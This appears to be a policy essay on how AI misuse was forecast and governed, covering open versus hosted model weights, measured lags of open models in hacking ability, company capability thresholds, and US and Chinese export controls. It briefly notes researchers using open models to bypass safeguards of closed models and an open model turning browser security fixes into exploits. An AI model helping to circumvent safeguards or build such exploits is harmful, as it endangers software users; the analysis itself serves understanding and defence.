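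Forecasters can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the scale, a defence that is fairly convincing for scams but less so for images. Few people in 2018 expected a single cheap model to hold a conversation in almost any language. But the 2018 report showed computer-generated faces improving from crude to almost photographic between 2014 and 2017, and it argued that AI tools spread quickly and make attacks cheaper. Forecasters who applied that reasoning to the face-swapping software already on Reddit would have predicted many more victims, most of them not famous.

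Forecasters may have missed this because each case has only one victim, which is also why the London delegates ranked stalking low. A classmate using a nudifier app or a single request to Grok doesn't look like a security threat, but sexual images became a large-scale harm mostly because many people each targeted somebody they knew or followed.

### Should the worst harms come first?

Even so, the forecasters may still have had their priorities right. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, even though most years would pass without an attack. Societies can also learn from common harms by trial and error. Banks adjust their checks after a wave of fraud, and legislatures can pass a law against a new kind of abuse, but societies may not be able to correct their mistakes after a pandemic. Experts with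 limited time may therefore be right to focus on disasters that ordinary institutions are bad at preparing for.

This argument is a good defence of the EU's code of practice, which relies on other rules to cover the harms that small models can do. But it depends on those rules existing. For several years after 2018, most victims of sexual deepfakes had little legal protection, partly because few people with influence over AI policy had treated them as a priority.

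Severity does not explain what the 2018 forecast left out, either. Its 19 scenarios included criminals automating their payments and bots overwhelming a website, neither of which is a catastrophe, but omitted biological weapons, which could cause one. A ranking by severity would have put faked sexual images above automated payments, since such images can drive people out of their jobs and off the internet.

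## What became of the remedies the early warnings proposed?

In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked AI researchers to consider misuse when choosing projects and to warn people their work might endanger. They wanted the field to borrow methods from computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. They also suggested several ways of being less open, but only as questions for further study, because they saw clear benefits in the usual practice of publishing nearly everything.

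| Proposal in 2018 | Closest development by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policymakers work with technical researchers | The UK government's institute tests leading models, and the US has a voluntary testing scheme |
| Researchers take misuse into account | Companies assess new models against thresholds they set themselves |
| Borrow from computer security | Developers use red-teaming, but the custom of publishing flaws suits AI less well |
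| Involve more kinds of people | A US consultation on open models drew 332 comments |
| Review risks before publishing research | Companies review models before releasing them |
| Give customers access through a central provider | The usual arrangement for the most capable models |
| Share some work only with trusted organisations | Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview |

Most of the proposals survived in some form. In 2018 they mainly addressed which papers and code researchers should publish, but by 2026 the focus had shifted to who should be able to use a finished model.

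### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI borrowed this custom for the staged release of GPT-2, and some of its critics cited it to argue for publishing at once. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that lessons from computer security might not apply to AI.

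In their framework, a publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, a fix exists, and they can get the fix to everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can write a fix within weeks and distribute it online. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing it.

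Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI were hard to patch, like flaws in physical locks. Criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to phone calls and would sometimes mistake real voices for fake ones.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. The paper left out other benefits of publishing, such as faster science, and compared fields instead of counting cases. Still, later experience fits its argument fairly well. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no remedy comparable to the patch Mozilla can issue for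 a flaw in Firefox.

Researchers often defend a risky publication by pointing out that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This was harder to follow than their other advice. It works if the field can agree on a rule, but a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals.

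### From papers to access

Research can produce an idea, the code to carry it out, and the weights of a trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe expected weights to matter most to people who could not afford to train a model. With foundation models, that group came to include almost everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million. A fraudster can do very little with the research paper alone, but having the weights removes the need to train the model.

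OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers in 2020, which gave it an effective means of controlling how the model was used. By 2023 it offered GPT-4 in the same way, as Anthropic did Claude 2. Companies also had commercial reasons to host their models. Brundage and colleagues had warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really served a company's competitive interests, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is trying to prevent misuse or protect its business, since hosted access does both.

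In early 2023 Meta tried something in between, giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone leaked them, and anyone could download the model. Seger and colleagues expected more such leaks, because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and are easy to pass on.

Brundage and colleagues had predicted that limiting the spread of code would not fully work, because some people would ignore the limits and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They also asked how long central access would remain useful as computing improved. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in June 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000. The cost therefore halved roughly every:

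27 months / log₂(4.6 / 0.45) ≈ 8 months

Hosted access can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but probably not prevent it. It is also weak against people who steal a customer's login codes, buy access through a reseller, or train their own model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic had found cases of all three by September 2026.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Seger and colleagues argued later that year that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first. They did not think existing models had reached that point, and accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm. They worried that the next generation might help people make weapons or attack vital infrastructure.

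Seger and colleagues thought the comparison with open-source software was misleading. When programmers fix a flaw in ordinary software, most users want the new version, but someone who is exploiting a flaw in an open model has reason to keep the old one. Publishing one model can also help people attack others, and researchers had already used open models to develop attacks that got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues suggested pursuing the benefits of openness by other means, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

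Kapoor and colleagues gave those benefits more weight. With closed models, a few companies decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone. Companies also retire hosted models, which can make experiments impossible to repeat. Some safety research requires access to the weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else.

To assess the marginal risk, they proposed a test with six steps:

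1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six was the paper by Seger and colleagues, which was assessed on its treatment of cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

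This was a fair criticism of the research, but weak evidence that the risk was low. The two groups disagreed more about how to act without evidence than about the facts. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so evidence that arrives a year late is no help with that model. But restricting models because of harms nobody has measured would hurt people who use them for good purposes. The six-step test does not settle this disagreement because, as its inventors acknowledge, it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover threats that nobody has imagined.

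The US government took a middle position. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them and preparing to act. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore favoured monitoring and kept restrictions as an option.

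NTIA wanted the government to measure, among other things, how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones. It also admitted that waiting for evidence had a weakness, since signs of danger might appear only after somebody had released a model with the dangerous ability. Less than six months later, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

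Researchers have since measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the lag in both hacking and general ability.

| Measured by | When | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
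| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of open models shows no clear trend. It narrowed on AISI's tests, which had put it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch's figure for general ability rose slightly. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because the answers to public tests had leaked into training data.

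Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

How much the lag helps defenders depends on how quickly they can act, which was Shevlane and Dafoe's point about locks. Six months is long enough to patch a browser, but probably too short to replace all the old equipment in a hospital. It may also be too short to develop a vaccine or teach the public that a familiar voice may be fake.

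In June 2026 an AISI official, Andrew Strait, put the lag at five to seven months. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported the institute's warning that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to Mythos's. Counting from April, a five-to-seven-month lag would mean September to November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

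Even a browser can be vulnerable while security fixes are on their way to users. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The Epoch result weakens the 2024 estimate by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. They had assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance would not change dramatically. Defenders still have better models, but this helps less when an attacker can start from the published fix. The Epoch result comes from an experiment on exploiting known flaws rather than finding new ones, so the estimate may still be right for some kinds of attack.

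### Company thresholds

Companies now carry out a version of the risk review that Brundage and colleagues suggested for research papers. They use capability thresholds, each of which specifies a dangerous ability and the safeguards required for a model that has it. Anthropic introduced its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

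Under the original policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not establish that it was far enough below one. Anthropic first applied these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution and without having determined that the model needed them. They were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent the theft of its weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

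For the first aim, Anthropic added programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programs mainly target techniques for getting a model to give extended help with such a weapon, and are not meant to stop someone from getting a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights from theft. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, copying 256 gigabytes would take about three days, which would give security staff time to notice.

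These protections could hinder a terrorist group with modest resources. But Anthropic did not design the security standard to stop sophisticated insiders, and the filters did nothing about fraud, fake nudes or ordinary hacking. One company's threshold also cannot stop someone who uses another company's model.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped to use the evidence from its thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain results made a poor case for action.

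The most disputed change was to Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped this commitment and turned some of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, though it kept all its existing protections. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

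Shevlane and Dafoe's advice ran into this problem. If a careful company pauses and its rivals do not, the pause may achieve little. But the promise to stop also made a threshold a commitment rather than just a plan, and a company is most likely to find a reason to abandon that promise when it matters. Anthropic replaced that promise with one to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. These reports can show the public where safeguards fall short, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

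Anthropic has continued to revise the document, changing its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Some revision is sensible while the science of testing is so immature, but a company that writes its own thresholds is also free to change them. California, New York and the European Union have begun to limit this freedom a little by requiring leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

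### Giving defenders a head start

Brundage and colleagues suggested that trusted organisations might share AI research on hacking to find software flaws, while keeping it from everyone else. Anthropic did something very similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a limited release of Mythos Preview that gave defenders time to secure their software before attackers had a comparable model.

A project like this can protect many people who take no part in it. If Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. Brundage and colleagues had argued that small companies and individuals would need defences built into widely used technology, because few of them could defend themselves. The method does less for an organisation that runs its own unusual software.

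The head start was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI counted both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. After that launch, protecting the public depended less on who had access and more on how well those safeguards detected attacks.

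### Governments control access

Three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

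Thirty days is enough for many hacking tests, but not for a laboratory trial like the eight-week trial with novices. Outsiders cannot judge how good the government's tests are. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

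The June order shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn after its release, which it could not do with weights that people had already downloaded. But all customers, including honest ones, lost the models for 19 days. The order also affected only an American company, while the strongest open models come from China.

On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)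 adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

If officials apply the licensing strictly, Chinese companies may publish fewer of their best models, and the lag measured by AISI could grow. Under the draft, people abroad could still use the GLM-5.2 weights that Z.ai has already published.
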